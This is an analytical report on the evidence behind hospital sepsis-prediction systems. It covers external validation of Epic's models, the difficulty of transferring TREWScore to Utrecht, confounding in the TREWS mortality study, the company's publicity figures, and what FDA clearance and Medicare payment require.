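Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these hospitalizations, so under the strictest cutoff, patients the model flagged were no more likely to develop sepsis than other patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.47 for the same model at the same hospital, so a published AUROC for sepsis means little unless the study reports which predictions it counted.

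Reliance on doctors' decisions explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early in a hospital stay there is less data, and sepsis is harder to detect. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which suggests it did depend on treatment decisions. The cutoff may also be too strict in some cases, since a doctor can order a lactate test as a precaution without having recognized sepsis.

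Michigan may have been a difficult setting for the model. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A single external validation therefore can't establish how well a model will work at another hospital.

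Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

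This is a large improvement, though false alarms remain. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 percent, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The scores also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

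All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before the test, which used later patients. The study therefore cannot show how well the model would work at a hospital that installed it unadjusted. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### TREWScore in Utrecht

Saria's group trained the 2015 TREWScore on intensive-care records from a public American database. In a retrospective study, it predicted septic shock with an AUROC of 0.83, a median of 28.2 hours before onset. Epic's model predicts the onset of sepsis, which comes before septic shock.

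Researchers at the university hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, tried to implement the score in their own intensive care unit. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, looked for each of the 54 inputs that Saria's group had used in training. Of these, 31 were readily available, seven needed a change of units, 14 had to be calculated from other data, and one had to be extracted from written notes. They could not reproduce the last input, the time since a patient's first organ failure, because the 2015 paper had not defined it clearly enough.

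Eight of the available inputs depended on American diagnosis codes, for which the researchers substituted entries from a Dutch registry. Doctors have 24 hours after admission to complete those entries, so a live score might have to run without them. But the finished score uses only 26 of the 54 inputs, so a hospital that wanted to run it without retraining would have fewer to match.

The patients also differed. The researchers compared 18,013 stays in Utrecht with 53,330 in a later edition of the American database. Sepsis occurred in 14 percent of the Utrecht stays and 32 percent of the American ones, although the hospitals identified it differently. Patients were on ventilators in 86 percent of the Utrecht stays and 48 percent of the American ones. Among patients who went into shock, the median time to the first episode was 44.4 hours in Utrecht and 19.6 hours in the American data.

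Niemantsverdriet and colleagues then stopped because they judged that the likely benefit did not justify the work. Their study is evidence that the score is hard to transfer, but they never measured its accuracy on Utrecht patients, and it might have predicted shock there quite well. Three of the nine authors worked for SkylineDx, a Rotterdam diagnostics company, and another held a fellowship from Abbott Diagnostics. Those ties matter little for the count of inputs, which others can check, but they matter more for the judgment that the score was not worth the effort.

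The Utrecht counts do not apply to TREWS, the later hospital system, because it is a different product. Saria told the NSF audience that getting from the 2015 score to something usable took another ten years, and that her group had widened the range of inputs and improved the labels used for training. In her comparison, the wider inputs cut false alarms by 20 to 30 percent at sensitivities of 80 to 90 percent. But more inputs also mean more data to find and match at each new hospital. The Utrecht team was working from a published paper, whereas Saria's group has run TREWS at five hospitals, so the transfer is possible when the developers take part.

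## Studies of systems in use

When Saria and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the Johns Hopkins sepsis system was "beginning to demonstrate benefit", the studies they cited covered only prediction. In July 2022, Saria's group published its evidence on patients in three papers about TREWS. One compared deaths, one measured how clinicians responded to alerts and how soon treatment followed, and one reported interviews with users.

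### Deaths at five hospitals

Johns Hopkins ran TREWS at two academic and three community hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area. When the system detects signs of possible sepsis, it puts an icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record. A clinician can open the alert, see why it appeared, and enter whether the patient has sepsis. For the study of deaths, the researchers looked at sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before antibiotic treatment began, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

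The study covered 6,877 such patients. Prompt confirmation was associated with adjusted mortality 3.3 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7 percent, according to Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. These figures imply that about 14.3 percent of the promptly confirmed patients and 17.6 percent of the others died. The interval is well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

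Confounding is a more likely explanation. All 6,877 patients had alerts, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm promptly, so the groups were not randomized. Suppose that prompt confirmation doesn't help patients, and that 12 percent of patients with clear sepsis die, compared with 20 percent of those with ambiguous sepsis. Suppose also that clinicians confirm the clear cases faster, so these make up 80 percent of the prompt group but only 40 percent of the late group. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients in each group.

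| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 400 patients, 48 deaths |
| Ambiguous cases | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| Mortality | 13.6% | 16.8% |

The gap is 3.2 points, or 19 percent, about as large as the one in the study, although confirmation saved nobody.

Adjustment can remove such a gap. If the researchers know which cases were clear, they can compare only those and will find 12 percent mortality in both groups. Saria's group adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but this adjustment is only as good as the hospital record of those things. Suppose the record mislabels a quarter of the clear cases as ambiguous and a quarter of the ambiguous ones as clear. Mortality is still lower in the prompt group, both among patients labeled clear (12.6 against 14.7 percent)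 and among those labeled ambiguous (15.4 against 18.5 percent). Adjusting for the faulty label leaves about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap.

The numbers are invented, but clinicians at the five hospitals did behave somewhat like this. Saria's group found that they were more likely to dismiss an alert on a sepsis patient who lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night, and were less likely to respond within three hours when their unit had received many alerts in the past day. Adjusting for the patient's condition would not correct for a busy unit's effect on care. Confounding could also make the study understate the benefit, if clinicians hurried to some patients because they looked close to death.

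Azamfirei and colleagues, who were not involved in the research, conclude that its design cannot show that the alert caused the difference in deaths. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, rated the study at low risk of bias in its patients, predictors and outcome, but at high risk in its analysis. Their checklist was designed for prediction models, so the rating is only a rough guide for a study of deaths.

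Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, 18.7 percent is not the effect of installing TREWS. Clinicians would have recognized some of the promptly confirmed cases without an alert, and the patients in the late group also had TREWS. To estimate the effect of TREWS, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians had it with similar patients whose clinicians did not.

### Saria's case for pragmatic studies

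In the NSF lecture, Saria called large randomized trials "ridiculously expensive" and a key bottleneck in bringing new ideas into medicine. She proposed pragmatic studies, which test a tool in ordinary care. Hospitals can now build a tool into the electronic record, and clinicians already differ in how they practice. She argued that researchers can use this variation to design far cheaper trials that give high-quality evidence sooner.

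The argument holds when the variation has nothing to do with how sick the patients are. For example, two equally good doctors might work the same shift, one answering every alert at once and the other habitually leaving them. If patients go to whichever doctor is free, comparing the two doctors' patients comes close to a randomized trial. The five-hospital comparison was weaker because the same doctor may confirm one alert and dismiss the next based on how the patient looks.

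A cheap study can also be randomized. Johns Hopkins switched TREWS on at one hospital after another, and the study of clinicians' responses lists start dates from April 2018 to May 2019. If the health system had randomized the order, the rollout would have been a randomized trial, with the hospitals still waiting as the comparison group. Five hospitals are very few for a trial, so randomizing individual wards would have given stronger evidence, and the software would have cost much the same.

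Saria also described a randomized experiment in which her group had doctors read chest X-rays with advice from an AI, some of it correct and some incorrect, and with different kinds of explanation. When the advice was correct, doctors' accuracy improved more if the explanation pointed to a place in the image than if it showed similar images. Explanations that pointed to a place were more likely to sway doctors who were not radiologists. The researchers could give wrong advice on purpose because no patient's care depended on the answers.

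### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

Al-Juhani and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of machine-learning sepsis warnings in adult emergency departments, published between 2015 and mid-2025. One was a randomized trial at a single emergency department in Thailand. With the alert, 68 percent of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60 percent under standard care. The reviewers rated the trial at low risk of bias in all four areas of their checklist.

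Because the alert was assigned at random, this study gives better evidence of cause and effect than the TREWS study, though on a less important question. The alert led to about eight more patients in every 100 getting antibiotics within the hour. It is hard to say how many lives that saves. Azamfirei and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4 to 7 percent higher risk of death in adults, but patients who wait longer for antibiotics may differ in other ways, as may patients whose alerts are confirmed late.

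Al-Juhani and colleagues judged the evidence of better patient outcomes in their review to be inconsistent overall. Some studies reported fewer deaths and less organ failure, but most of the eleven were retrospective. The review excluded research done only outside emergency departments, so it does not cover all trials of sepsis alerts.

Some of the people using TREWS wanted trial evidence too. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, one of the five. All of them compared TREWS favorably with the rule-based alert it had replaced, which one doctor called "irritating". When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before the patient had apparent symptoms, some suggested evidence from clinical trials or seeing a dismissed patient turn out to have sepsis. That hospital's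 version of TREWS alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because they wanted something they could check at the bedside.

### The company's figures

On 12 May 2026 Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis system. The statement, in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, cites the 2022 research for an 18 percent lower likelihood of death among patients, 89 percent adoption, and detection 5.7 hours earlier.

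The company wrote that sepsis patients are "18% less likely to die in the hospital" when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The number is right, even slightly low, but most readers will take the sentence to mean that acting on the alerts prevents those deaths, which the study cannot show. The company also gives the size of the study as 764,707 patient encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis. The comparison of deaths covers 6,877 patients, or 39 percent of the sepsis cases and less than 1 percent of the encounters.

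Earlier publicity described the results less carefully. The World Economic Forum (2022) wrote that patients were 20 percent less likely to die of sepsis "because" the system catches symptoms hours earlier, and quoted Saria as saying "we're seeing lives saved". In the NSF lecture, she spoke of "real impact on human life" and mortality reductions of nearly 20 percent.

The 89 percent is the share of alerts that a clinician ever evaluated, including those the clinician dismissed. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 53 percent of alerts within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. The response rate is still impressive, since clinicians respond to only 6 to 45 percent of alerts from most of the systems that Henry and colleagues cite.

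Clinicians' confirmations are a weak test of accuracy because the clinicians had already seen the alert when they entered their opinions. Saria's group also identified sepsis afterward by applying fixed criteria to the records. By that standard, 8,033 of the 31,591 flagged stays had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 25 percent, and TREWS had caught 82 percent of all sepsis cases. Both figures are much better than those of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, although the patients and the definitions of sepsis differed. The group recognized that false alarms could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but had no suitable way to measure this and left it to later work.

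In the lecture, Saria explained that the 5.7-hour lead time came from patients who developed sepsis and later died in the hospital, during a period when TREWS ran in the background without affecting care. The company presents the figure as a general lead time, although it covers only these worst cases.

The closest measure of the effect on treatment is the time to antibiotics, which Al-Juhani and colleagues put at about 1.8 hours shorter when clinicians responded promptly. Saria's group obtained this figure by comparing alerts that clinicians confirmed within three hours with alerts they dismissed or did not evaluate in that time. A doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who has recorded the opposite, so part of the 1.8 hours reflects the doctor's diagnosis and would probably exist without any alert.

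Saria has a financial interest in how people read these results. She runs Bayesian Health and owns shares in it. Under a license agreement with the company, she, her co-author Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins are entitled to part of the revenue, and the university also owns shares. The researchers disclosed this, and Johns Hopkins reviewed and approved the arrangement. These interests are not evidence that the figures are wrong, but a study by an outside group would be more valuable than another from Johns Hopkins because the people who built the system also studied it.

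### What clearance and payment required

The FDA cleared the system through its 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The company must submit evidence that the device performs as well as the predicate, but it does not normally need a trial showing that the device improves patient outcomes.

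Accuracy alone may be enough for FDA authorization. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which has that authorization, had an AUROC of 0.81 in external validation. Azamfirei and colleagues point out that such figures do not show that patients are treated faster or are more likely to survive. Bayesian says its own system is the first that the FDA has cleared to flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it. That is a real difference in what the product does, but it does not show whether the system reduces deaths.

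In May the company also expected Medicare to start paying hospitals in October for using the system, according to BioSpace's *Bayesian Health Receives First Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. On 2 September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that it had won a New Technology Add-on Payment. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, and this program pays extra when the hospital uses an approved new technology.

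For fiscal 2027, a company could apply through two pathways. The traditional pathway requires it to show that its technology is a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. The alternative pathway is for technologies with a special FDA status and requires proof only that they are costly, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). One such status, the Breakthrough Device designation, lets a device qualify without showing substantial clinical improvement, the law firm Ropes & Gray writes in *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough Devices* (2026).

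Bayesian's system has that designation. Of the 19 new technologies Medicare approved for fiscal 2027, 16 came through the alternative pathway, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. Bayesian very probably used it too, in which case Medicare did not require proof that patients do better. Starting with the fiscal 2028 applications, every applicant must demonstrate substantial clinical improvement, according to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*.

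Few cleared AI devices have published evidence on patients' health. Lunde (2026), of the University of Bergen, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5 percent, were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. For three devices, researchers had assessed patient-centered outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and the FDA's reliance on predicates (earlier devices to which new ones are compared).

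The search can miss studies that nobody registered or that do not name the product. Deaths would also be an odd measure for some of these devices, such as software that only measures structures in a scan. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only about 2 percent of the devices. Bayesian's clearance came five months after the survey's cutoff. Bayesian's five-hospital study did count deaths, so although the study was observational, the system has better evidence than nearly all the devices in the survey.
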